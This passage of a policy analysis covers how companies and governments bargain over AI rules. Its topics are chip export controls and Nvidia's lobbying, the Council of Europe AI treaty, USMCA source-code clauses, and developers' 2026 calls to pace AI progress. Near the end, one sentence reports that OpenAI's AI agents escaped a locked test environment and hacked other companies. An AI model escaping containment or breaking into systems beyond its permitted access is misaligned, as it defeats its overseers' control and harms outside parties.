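The Commission hopes for a global AI agreement, beyond having other countries imitate its rules. It renewed its push after the American midterm elections, and Virkkunen, its technology commissioner, is pursuing an agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw an opening in working with the new Congress but said it would take time. If the Commission offered the code's safety chapter as a first draft, American negotiators could not easily call it unworkable,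 because most leading American developers have already agreed to follow it.

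## Chip export controls and bargaining with China and allies

The EU bargained with access to its market, and the US government's nearest equivalent in talks with China is access to chips. Companies need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to ship the most powerful AI chips, or the machines that make them, to China and certain other countries. The security argument is that advanced AI requires many of these chips, China cannot make enough of its own, and its armed forces could use the ones it buys. But a president can change the rules without a vote in Congress, and so can also offer chips in exchange for something else. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the administration had made Nvidia's H20 chip part of a deal with China over rare-earth magnets.

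### The decisions of 2025

In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule. The rule kept China barred from buying advanced chips, but it mostly concerned other countries. The United States and 18 close partners could buy the chips freely. About 120 other countries, including India and Switzerland, faced caps, which they could raise by signing a security agreement with Washington.

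Nvidia attacked the rule at once, and Microsoft asked the new administration to drop the caps on friendly countries. Anthropic wanted to keep the rule and tighten parts of it. It wrote that smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps, which Nvidia dismissed as "tall tales". BIS withdrew the rule in May, two days before companies had to comply. Washington thereby gave up a standing offer of chips in return for security agreements, and has since bargained with countries such as Saudi Arabia one at a time.

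Nvidia had designed its H20 chip to fall just below the limits on sales to China. The Trump administration banned sales of the chip to China in April 2025, and Nvidia warned investors of a $5.5 billion charge. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, appealed to President Trump in person. In July the administration reversed the ban, and in August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from chip sales to China. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, describes the reversals as a break with the long-standing American position that security controls are not up for negotiation.

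Either Nvidia's lobbying or the magnet talks could explain the July decision to allow H20 sales to China. China had restricted exports of magnets that American carmakers needed, so the administration had a reason to allow the sales even if Nvidia had not lobbied. Nvidia gained less than it had hoped because the Chinese government told companies not to buy the H20. The government cited security, but Khawam thinks it more likely wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers and hold out for better chips.

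The next dispute was over the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones for AI chips. Supporters argued it would ease shortages at home, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025). The Senate passed it as part of the annual defence bill, but after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it, House and Senate negotiators left it out of the final text in December.

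The campaign of nearly $10.5 million that CBS News attributed to Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association took place in this period. The sum is small compared with Nvidia's sales in China, where it sold $2.4 billion worth of its less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026. If half of that was profit, raising the chance of keeping a single quarter's sales by one percentage point would have covered the cost of the whole campaign.

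That same December, Trump announced that he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 and a comparable AMD chip, the MI325X. The Treasury would collect 25 per cent through a tariff on chips bound for China. Critics question whether the tariff is lawful, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

BIS set the terms for chip exports to China in January 2026. Exporters had to certify, among other things, that their Chinese customers screened users to keep out the military. Shipments of each chip could not exceed 50 per cent of its US sales. Lutnick told Congress that Nvidia "must live with" the conditions. Khawam reports that the cap still allowed the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200 chips, about twice what Chinese factories were likely to make in 2026. Buying up to the cap would have roughly tripled China's new supply for the year.

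China bought less than the cap allowed. Its government told large technology companies to pause their orders, then approved some purchases while reportedly requiring the buyers to take Chinese chips as well. Nvidia had won most of the American decisions of 2025 but gained little from the biggest of them. By November 2026 it had stopped selling licensed H200s and was telling investors to expect no revenue from China.

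### Three bills in the 2026 defence bill

In response to the H200 decision, Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act within two weeks, as Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) reported. The bill would let Congress review chip sales as it reviews arms sales. Mast's committee approved it in January by 42 votes to 2, although David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, endorsed a post calling the bill an attack on presidential authority.

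Shortly before that vote, about a dozen conservative influencers attacked the bill within a two-day span. Their posts shared phrases, and two contained the same typing error. Mast blamed Huang and his "paid minions". Khawam notes that nobody has identified who paid for the posts, if anyone did, and that Nvidia has not confirmed any connection.

Two more bills joined it. The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling. The MATCH Act, which appeared in April, deals with chipmaking machines (Bloomberg Government, *US Lawmakers Propose Crackdown on Chip Tool Sales to China*, 2026). The table gives their main terms as lawmakers prepared them for the defence bill. Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips after the H200.

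| Bill | Main terms | Concessions during 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China, gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and limits Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad | Ban shortened from two years to 18 months |
| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or stock monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad | No large change reported |
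| MATCH Act | Holds Dutch and Japanese toolmakers to American limits on selling and servicing machines in China | Servicing needs American permission, where earlier drafts banned it |

By July all three were in the Senate's defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, a news item that Senator Jim Banks's office republished. It reported significant opposition to each from the technology industry. The Chinese government also objected, calling the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

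The defence bill faced opposition unrelated to its chip measures. The House passed its version by only 216 votes to 212 because most Democrats opposed the war in Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked the other version a week earlier (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). A company that disliked the chip measures could therefore hope the whole bill would fail.

According to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026), the two companies were asking the White House in September to get the provisions removed or softened. Their plan resembled the one that worked in 2025, which was to let the Senate act and then win in the last round of drafting. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who supports all three bills, pressed Trump to confirm that Huang would not be at the negotiating table.

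### The scandal around Nvidia's chief executive

In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied against the restrictions, arguing that they would help Chinese competitors. In July, after Huang met President Trump, Nvidia said the government had assured it that licences would be granted. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a trade agreement with China on rare earth magnets.

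Accounts of Huang's current position conflict because it changed twice in eleven days. He resigned on 12 November, and the board rejected his offer to return five days later. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) reports that the board reinstated him on 23 November and that he is now Nvidia's chief executive and president. The vote was unanimous. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports Trump's statement that the attorney general knew of nothing to suggest Huang had broken the law. Congress is still investigating the affair and the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China, and Nvidia's own investigation also continues.

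The allegations are a rare shock to a company's standing that did not come from a change in the policy itself. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) predicted that they would help the three bills. On the day Huang resigned, House Speaker Mike Johnson saw growing consensus in Congress for limiting chip exports (CNA's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026)). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott became the last lawmaker to agree to put the bills in the final defence package. Shortly afterwards, he opened a televised hearing at which senators questioned Huang.

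The White House usually asks for changes during the final round of drafting. This time the three bills came through that round nearly intact, according to *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. At the hearing, Huang said that the best chips should go to American companies. Senator Jim Banks, who had led the GAIN AI Act, then told him that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose the act. Huang replied that he did not know the details of that bill.

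House Republicans published the final text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) on 8 December. The bill orders the Commerce Department to refuse all licences to export the most advanced chips to companies in China, Russia and several other countries, and limits shipments of other covered chips to China and Macau to half the volume shipped to US users, according to RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026). On 9 December it still had to pass both chambers and get Trump's signature. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so this one will probably become law in some form.

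It is unclear whether the scandal caused Nvidia's loss. The company had defeated a similar measure at the same stage a year earlier with a similar budget, but the scandal was not the only thing that had changed since then. The bills had won large majorities in committee long before November, and Republicans had just lost control of Congress.

The bill's content suggests another explanation, because much of it turns the administration's existing policy into law. Trump had often said that China should not get Blackwell chips, so the White House had little reason to help Nvidia on that point. The 50 per cent limit on less advanced chips resembles the one BIS had set in January. The administration's own wishes therefore predict the result about as well as Nvidia's loss of standing does. The scandal may have mattered most for the provisions that go beyond existing policy, such as tracking and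 review by Congress.

The government also had influence over companies. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said of Huang's return. Huang regained his post as chief executive with the president's help, which leaves him in a poor position to fight the president over a licence.

### What Nvidia, Anthropic and the cloud providers want

Nvidia argues that Chinese companies will buy from Huawei if they cannot buy from Nvidia. Officials who agreed said that Chinese reliance on American technology was good for security, according to Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* (2025). Sacks added that strict controls had helped Huawei and another Chinese chipmaker, Cambricon, gain customers while American companies lost revenue. If China depends on American chips, Washington can threaten to cut off the supply later.

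Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared selling chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the controls, since its Chinese competitors would use the chips. The more detailed case for controls rests on China's shortage of computing power, which Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, calls the main thing stopping China from overtaking the United States in AI. In January 2026 Alibaba's leading AI scientist put the chance that a Chinese company would lead the world in AI within five years at no more than 20 per cent, and gave the shortage as the main reason.

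Much of this dispute depends on whether demand or production limits Huawei's sales. Chinese developers want more chips than Chinese factories can make, so Huawei can probably sell most of what it produces whether or not Nvidia is in the market, and American chips would mainly add to China's total. For the next few years, this favours controls. Nvidia's argument would be strong if Huawei lacked customers, because a ban on Nvidia would then supply them.

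Nvidia's argument is stronger over the long term, because a guaranteed home market encourages investment in new factories. But it is unclear whether sales would keep China dependent. Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association told state media in January that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better". China's government already protects its chip industry by making companies buy Chinese chips alongside imported ones.

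AMD has sided with Nvidia because the same rules cover its chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the diffusion rule and campaigned for export sales, but its members do not all benefit equally from those sales. Micron, an American memory chipmaker, competes with the Chinese companies CXMT and YMTC, which the MATCH Act would cut off from advanced tools.

Cloud providers have mixed interests. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft and Amazon supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have moved them ahead of Chinese buyers in the queue for chips. The version of the AI OVERWATCH Act that Mast's committee approved exempted qualifying American providers from some licences when they install chips in countries that are not on the restricted list. That would help Microsoft or Amazon build in Southeast Asia and make it easier for the US government to offer data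 centres to friendly countries. But the bill's limits on remote access would cause providers to lose Chinese customers.

When other American companies support controls, it is somewhat easier for politicians who favor them to answer the charge that they are hurting American business. But Nvidia has more at stake than those companies do. China is a market worth tens of billions of dollars to Nvidia, while a cloud provider gains only a somewhat better place in the queue for chips.

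### ASML, Tokyo Electron and their governments

Controls on chips achieve less if China can make its own, which requires foreign machines from companies such as the Netherlands' ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. The Dutch and Japanese governments limit sales of advanced machines to China but still let the two companies maintain machines already in Chinese factories. The United States bars its own toolmakers from doing this work in advanced Chinese factories. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, such servicing provides up to 25 per cent of a company's income.

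The MATCH Act gives the Dutch and Japanese governments 150 days to adopt American export limits. If they don't, the United States would impose its own limits through the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. Machines made by ASML and Tokyo Electron contain American technology.

American toolmakers would welcome the same limits on their competitors. But the act would also write the controls on their own sales into law, so no later president could relax them without Congress. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA took in a combined $19 billion from China in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. They have reason to want the act to restrict ASML without writing their own limits into law.

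ASML expects about 20 per cent of this year's revenue to come from China, and it has great influence in Dutch politics. When it was considering expansion abroad in 2024, the Dutch government promised €2.5 billion for housing, transport and training in the Eindhoven region, where the company is based. Peter Wennink, its chief executive at the time of the 2023 controls, argued, as Nvidia does about chips, that China would develop the machines itself if it could not buy them.

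The Dutch trade minister has told parliament that the government opposes the MATCH Act's reach beyond American borders, according to a reader's comment under the ChinaTalk article that links to the letters. The comment adds that Dutch diplomats have told Congress the same. This position suits ASML, but a government might object to foreign control of its exports whatever its companies wanted, and there is little public evidence of what ASML asked for.

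Japan's government also has to consider companies that don't make chipmaking tools. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Toyota had privately warned officials that China might respond to new chip controls by cutting off minerals that carmakers need. That risk gave Toyota a reason to narrow the range of joint controls Japan would accept.

The threat in the MATCH Act works by making it worse for an ally to refuse an agreement. Suppose joint controls would cost the Netherlands 10 in lost business and bring it 3 in security, a net loss of 7. The Dutch government would refuse them if refusal had no consequences. But suppose the United States would then impose the same controls anyway, and the Netherlands would lose a further 2 by giving up authority over its own exports. Refusal would then mean a loss of 9, so the Dutch government would do better to agree.

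The threat works only if the Dutch government believes it, however. If the United States might back down and leave everything as it was, then on these numbers the Dutch government should agree only if it thinks the chance of enforcement is above 78 per cent. The United States has backed down before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies' European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk argues that the present case is different, because the allies have negotiated over chip tools for years and mainly have company profits at stake.

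Nvidia's lobbying makes this bargain harder to reach. Dutch officials can ask why ASML should give up servicing income while Washington licenses H200 sales and takes a quarter of the proceeds. The two companies' interests in China also conflict, because each would gain if the controls fell on the other. Limits on chipmaking tools hold down Chinese chip output, which leaves more demand for Nvidia's chips if Nvidia is allowed to sell them. When Nvidia's sales are limited instead, Chinese factories have a reason to order more machines.

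### Which agreements the lobbying helps

For a trade deal that exchanges chips for minerals or tariff cuts, lobbying for sales widens the American win-set by adding agreements in which China gets better chips. The defence bill would narrow it by ruling out, for 18 months, any deal that includes Blackwell chips.

Deals involving the H200 would remain possible. If the final bill keeps the procedure that Khawam describes, Congress could stop a licence only by passing a resolution that the president could veto. Lawmakers have introduced about 300 such resolutions against arms sales since the 1970s, and none has blocked a sale. The procedure has more effect informally, because the State Department usually holds back an arms sale while a senior committee member objects to it.

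A narrower win-set can help negotiators. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the economic talks with China, told lawmakers during debate on an earlier bill that it was useful to be able to say "I'm happy to refer things to the Hill". ChinaTalk compares the MATCH Act to the Jackson–Vanik amendment of 1974, which limited trade with the Soviet Union, and argues that such laws let a president refuse concessions without taking the blame. But they can also cause a deal to collapse. The Soviet government cancelled its trade agreement with the United States in January 1975 because of the amendment.

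The effect on an AI safety agreement is harder to judge. Suppose the Chinese government values access to chips at 10 and counts letting outsiders test Chinese models as a loss of 6. If it can get the chips only by accepting the tests, it gains 4 and signs. It has nothing to gain by signing if Nvidia is already free to sell it chips, or if American law bans the sales whatever China promises. Chips are therefore most useful to American negotiators when sales are banned but the president can allow them.

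By this reasoning, Nvidia's success in loosening export controls in 2025 used up leverage. The known conditions on H200 sales cover money, volumes and military users, but not the safety of Chinese models. An 18-month ban on Blackwell chips also removes leverage, because negotiators can't offer to lift it unless Congress agrees. Nvidia's best counterargument is that sales make China dependent on American chips, so Washington can threaten to cut off the supply in every later negotiation. But the H20 ban of April 2025 showed Beijing how quickly that supply could stop, and Beijing has since tried to avoid depending on it.

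The best argument for controls is that a country short of chips has more to gain from an agreement. This assumes that China wants the chips more than it minds the tests, which its reluctance to buy puts in doubt. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the reluctance is "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". But the further ahead the United States is, the less it may see a need for limits that bind both countries, so a shortage that widens the range of safety agreements China would accept could narrow the range the United States would accept.

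Nvidia's top lawyer testified to Congress that the company had accepted "non-public" conditions from Chinese regulators to win approval for a deal, according to PBS News' *Nvidia and China agreed to ‘non-public’ conditions for key technology, testimony shows* (2026). American officials who rely on Nvidia's advice about China would need to know what those conditions are.

Nvidia's position has moved on chip tracking, which matters for agreements that need inspectors to count chips. Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had said that tracking technology was untested and might not be feasible, which made any agreement that relied on it look unrealistic. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 30 November Nvidia announced it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track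 processors for US government audits. Three days later Huang acknowledged to senators that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. The announcement weakens the industry group's objection, and so could widen the win-set for agreements that depend on tracking. However, the software would have to report accurately even when the chips' owner wanted to hide them, and a smuggler could try to run the chips without it.

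## Which companies a treaty covers and what trade rules forbid

A government that signs an AI agreement may promise only to restrain its own officials, or also to control its companies. Negotiations on the first binding international treaty on AI nearly failed over this choice. The treaty comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. A committee of its member governments began work on it in 2022. The United States, Canada, Japan and Israel took part as observers, which could negotiate but not vote.

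### Public bodies by default, companies by choice

*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) compares the treaty's published drafts. The first, from June 2022, covered the design and use of AI whether a public body or a company was responsible. By July 2023 the drafters had removed direct regulation of companies, along with specific rights such as the right to human review.

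In mid-2023 the United States proposed an opt-in, under which the treaty would cover only public bodies and companies working for them unless a country declared that it was including other companies. EU officials preferred an opt-out, with all companies covered unless a country declared an exemption. A country could end up with the same obligations either way, but under an opt-out the US government would have had to announce that it was exempting its companies from a human rights treaty.

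A draft the Council of Europe (2023) published that December still contained three versions of the clause. One did not distinguish between public bodies and companies. Another applied the treaty to public bodies and asked governments to take "appropriate steps" on companies. The third covered both, but let governments deal with the risks from companies "progressively".

In January 2024, the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies, according to the law firm Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). The European Commission offered an opt-out, but that did not settle the dispute.

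Britain was the only one of these five countries with a vote, so the threat's force depended on how much the other negotiators wanted the five to sign. Drawing on interviews with people involved in the talks, Hoxtell found in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025) that the Commission and many EU governments, including those of France and Germany, cared more about attracting many countries than about an ambitious text. They would lose little from a weak treaty, because the AI Act would regulate companies in the EU anyway.

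The Council of Europe (2024) opened the final text for signature that September. Each party must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, the party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It must declare whether it will do this by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures".

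The Council of Europe's explanatory report on the treaty accepts that these measures may include "administrative and voluntary measures". A government could therefore cite promises like those that companies made to the White House in 2023 as part of its compliance with a binding treaty.

The final text gives every party a duty to deal with the risks its companies cause, whereas the American proposal would have let a country say nothing about its companies. The Commission also won the requirement that each party declare how it will meet this duty. These terms count against Hoxtell's conclusion that the opt-in approach prevailed.

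By late October 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database, but only the EU had ratified it. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count toward those three.

Only three signatories had declared how they would treat companies. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies, and the EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without naming any. The database lists no declaration from the United States, Britain, Canada or Japan, which can wait until they ratify the treaty to make one.

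### Did companies shape the American position?

The final clause suits American developers, and companies had a chance to influence it. Meta, Microsoft, IBM and the International Chamber of Commerce were among the private participants. A leaked set of comments on the first draft includes submissions from corporations, according to Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence*. Companies wanted and got a treaty with no detailed new duties and a narrow definition of AI that matched the one used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

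Yet companies said little during the talks. Hoxtell reports that they realised early that the treaty would give them little trouble. Far fewer of their representatives attended the full meetings after July 2023, when the committee published the draft that no longer regulated companies directly. Companies may have had nothing left to ask for. But negotiators may also have dropped direct regulation early to avoid a fight, as in Buzard's model of trade agreements.

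The main alternative explanation is that the Biden administration could not promise more than existing law allowed. Congress had passed no general law on AI, and President Biden's executive order applied largely to federal agencies. Hoxtell found that American negotiators accepted coverage of government contractors because Congress had already given the government authority over them. Those contractors include some of the largest cloud providers and AI developers. If the negotiators had mainly wanted to please these companies, they would probably have tried to leave contractors out as well.

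The American position also predates the AI industry. When the United States ratified the UN convention against racial discrimination in 1994, it refused to accept any duty to regulate private conduct beyond what its Constitution and laws required. Most rights in the US Constitution restrain governments rather than companies, so diplomats who followed this precedent would have resisted a treaty that covered companies by default, regardless of what AI developers wanted.

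Another possible reason is that a treaty needs a two-thirds majority in the Senate. Presidents sometimes avoid that vote by joining an agreement that existing law already lets them carry out, as President Obama did with a convention on mercury pollution in 2013. A treaty limited mostly to public bodies would have been easier to join this way. This explanation has less direct support, because the officials in Hoxtell's account stress the limits of executive power rather than a fear of losing in the Senate.

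Legal authority and habit could also explain how other governments behaved. Britain's comments on the first draft did not ask for the treaty to cover companies. Statewatch notes that these were "initial official-level views", written while Britain was between governments, so the position may have started with civil servants. Canada backed the United States even though it was then proposing a law to regulate companies' use of AI. It may have cared more about getting an American signature than about protecting companies.

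The two sides reversed roles on national security. American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, partly to prevent governments that abuse human rights from joining while exempting their security services. The Commission refused because EU member states had not authorized it to negotiate on the subject. On both issues, negotiators' positions reflected the powers they had at home.

The evidence supports limited legal authority as the main cause better than it supports direct lobbying, but there is little of it. The Council of Europe keeps governments' positions confidential, and its *Meeting Report* (2024) on the January talks lists the treaty's scope as an open issue without identifying who held which position. Officials also have a motive to tell interviewers that a political choice was legally necessary.

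Companies could also have had an effect earlier. If their lobbying helped keep Congress from passing an AI law, it also helped keep treaties that bind companies out of the American win-set, even if no company raised the subject with the negotiators.

### What source-code clauses forbid

The convention leaves governments free to regulate companies, but a trade agreement can limit that freedom. The digital trade chapter of the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since July 2020, protects source code, the instructions that programmers write. Under Article 19.16, a government may not demand access to the source code of software owned by a company from another member country as a condition of letting anyone import, sell or use that software. The article also protects any algorithm expressed in the code, meaning a defined sequence of steps for solving a problem.

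An earlier version of the rule, in the 2016 Trans-Pacific Partnership, covered only mass-market software and left out software for critical infrastructure. The USMCA's negotiators dropped both limits and extended the rule to algorithms.

The clause has a reasonable purpose, since a government that demands source code could pass it to a local competitor. American companies had long complained of such demands in China. Secrecy can also help with safety, because a spy could steal any additional copy of a frontier developer's code.

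The agreement has several exceptions:

- A regulator or court may demand code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, if it protects the code from unauthorised disclosure.
- The chapter does not apply to government procurement, so a ministry can insist on seeing the code of software it buys.
- General exceptions allow measures that are necessary for purposes such as protecting human life.
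- A separate exception lets a government take measures that it considers necessary for its essential security.

Software companies and their allies want to keep or extend the clause. Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes these rules, names nine of them in *Big Tech Pushes for More Giveaways in USMCA Review*. They include the US Chamber of Commerce, the Business Software Alliance, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which is the parent organisation of the Center for Data Innovation. ITIF's *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026) defends the protection of source code and algorithms, and counts the procurement exemption among the chapter's flaws.

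The clause protects only companies from other member countries, so the US government can still demand code from OpenAI, but the Canadian and Mexican governments face limits on doing so. Since most of North America's frontier developers are American, the clause mainly restricts those two countries.

### The United States changes its mind at the WTO

The United States also sought a source-code rule in the World Trade Organization's talks on electronic commerce, where it would have bound more countries. In October 2023 it withdrew support for that proposal and for others on the free flow of data and where companies must store it. The office of the US Trade Representative, then led by Katherine Tai, said that countries were still debating how to regulate data and source code, and that trade rules should not prejudge the result.

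Business groups protested, and Ron Wyden, the Democrat who chaired the Senate committee responsible for trade, called the decision a win for China. Senator Elizabeth Warren and other critics of large technology companies welcomed it. The industry's associations had backed the old position, so the decision shows that their influence has limits.

The negotiating text that most participants settled on in July 2024 had no rule on source code. The United States did not endorse even this narrower version, and said the text's security exception needed more work.

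The withdrawal left more options for later AI agreements. If many countries had accepted a broad ban on demanding source code, each might have needed an exception or a new negotiation before it could promise to inspect foreign developers' code.

### The USMCA review and pressure on foreign laws

The USMCA requires its members to decide after six years whether to extend it. ITIF's *Comments to USTR Regarding the Trade Agreement* (2025) urged the US government to extend the agreement. The think tank CSIS took a similar view of the digital chapter in *Reinforce, Don't Reopen*, which put North America's cross-border digital trade at more than $250 billion a year.

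On 1 July 2026 the United States declined to extend the USMCA "in its current form", according to White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026). The agreement remains in force, and the three countries will review it every year until they extend it or it expires in 2036. The refusal went against ITIF's request, but it gives American negotiators a chance to demand stronger digital rules in return for an extension. By October the digital chapter was under negotiation, but its legal rules had not changed, according to ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker* (2026).

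Congress could complicate a major revision of the USMCA. The Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review* explains that Congress approved the agreement under Trade Promotion Authority, which expired in 2021. That procedure guaranteed a vote without amendments, the kind of ratification vote Putnam assumed. Without it, legislators could try to amend the bill implementing a revised agreement, and companies would have another chance to influence the terms.

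The Trump administration has also used tariffs directly against foreign digital laws. It paused its technology deal with Britain partly over such laws and pressed the EU to change its code for general-purpose AI. Its clearest success was in Canada. On 27 June 2025, President Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's 3 per cent tax on the revenue of large digital companies. Two days later, the Canadian government said it would repeal the tax.

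American technology companies had opposed Canada's digital tax for years, but Canada dropped it only when its access to the American market was at risk. Britain kept its digital tax under similar pressure. A trade war would have hurt Canada far more than Britain, because Canada sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States.

In December 2025 the US Trade Representative's office threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies if the EU did not change its treatment of American ones. It named Mistral, SAP and Spotify among the possible targets. Such a threat gives European companies a reason to ask their governments for looser digital rules, even if the existing rules do them little harm. It could therefore widen the range of trade deals weakening digital regulation that European governments could get approved at home.

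Companies' aims are easier to trace in this pressure than in the Strasbourg talks. The Trade Representative's office asks for public comments on foreign trade barriers every year, and the 2026 deadline is 29 October. Researchers can compare the laws companies complain about with those the government later attacks.

### Inspecting a model under a source-code clause

Suppose the United States and Canada agree in 2030 to inspect highly capable AI models before anyone can sell them. Canada then passes a law under which an American developer must let Canadian inspectors test how the model behaves, examine its weights, and read its training code.

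A requirement to hand over an AI model's training code before selling the model is very close to what Article 19.16 of the USMCA forbids. The article would not stop inspectors from testing the model, since they can do this without seeing any code. It probably would not protect the model's weights either, because these are numbers produced by training, not instructions that someone wrote, although a lawyer might argue that they express an algorithm.

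Canada could reply that it was carrying out a "specific" inspection, which the clause allows. The wording also leaves room for the developer to answer that a routine demand made of every model is a condition of sale, not a specific inspection.

The developer could not bring a case under this clause itself and would have to persuade the US government to do so. An administration that had just agreed to inspections would probably refuse, but a later one might not. Suppose reading the code is worth 10 to Canada, and losing a dispute would lead to tariffs that cost it 40. Canada would then give up code inspection if it thought the chance of losing was above 25 per cent. A legal claim that would probably fail could therefore still remove some agreements with code inspection from Canada's win-set.

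Negotiators could state in the new agreement that it overrides the older clause. That would solve the problem between the United States and Canada, but if Mexico did not join, Canada would still owe Mexican companies the old protection. Negotiators could also amend the older clause to allow safety inspections before a sale. The 2020 trade agreement between Britain and the EU already has an exception for regulators that protect the safety of online users.

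Relying on the existing general exceptions would be riskier. To use the exception for protecting human life, Canada would have to show that reading the code was necessary, and the developer could argue that testing the model's behaviour was enough. The security exception leaves more to Canada's judgement. But if governments used it for routine product checks, other countries might use it to justify demanding trade secrets.

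Alternatively, each government could inspect only its own developers, which the clause does not restrict. American inspectors would read the American company's code and send Canada their findings. Fewer people would see the code, so the risk of theft would be lower. But Canada would have to trust American inspectors to report problems at companies that the US government wants to succeed.

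## AI developers that ask for international limits

In most of the negotiations described so far, companies asked governments to do less, but during 2026 the heads of several frontier developers asked them to do more, including limiting how fast AI improves. If these developers mean it, they could help governments approve agreements that developers might otherwise block.

### The requests of 2026

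In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of advanced models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes the reaction of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "We may have to pace the rate of AI development."

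A week after the disclosure, employees of competing developers published a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to "support an international effort" to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. An early version had 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. As Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they asked for the means to slow down, but not yet for a slowdown.

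Amodei did ask for a slowdown on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had advanced much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that a more capable group of agents like OpenAI's could cause catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have.
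2. Developers in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with legal help from their governments.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, with ways to verify compliance.

He committed Anthropic to the first step immediately and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. Altman agreed within hours, and Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the general direction. Parekh (2026) reports in *'All Together Now' in AI* that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had come out against a slowdown two days earlier.

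On 30 November Amodei outlined a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and let the government block dangerous training or releases. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on the same day Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, with developers proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. It reports that Hassabis, also that day, endorsed a proposal by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI.

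Most of the detail in these requests concerns domestic law. The July signatories wanted an international effort but did not name any countries or limits. Amodei set out five principles for Congress, but on China he mainly restated his September position that the United States should seek coordination on safety while "holding the line on export controls". The pact Hassabis endorsed is global, but its principle does not by itself limit anything.

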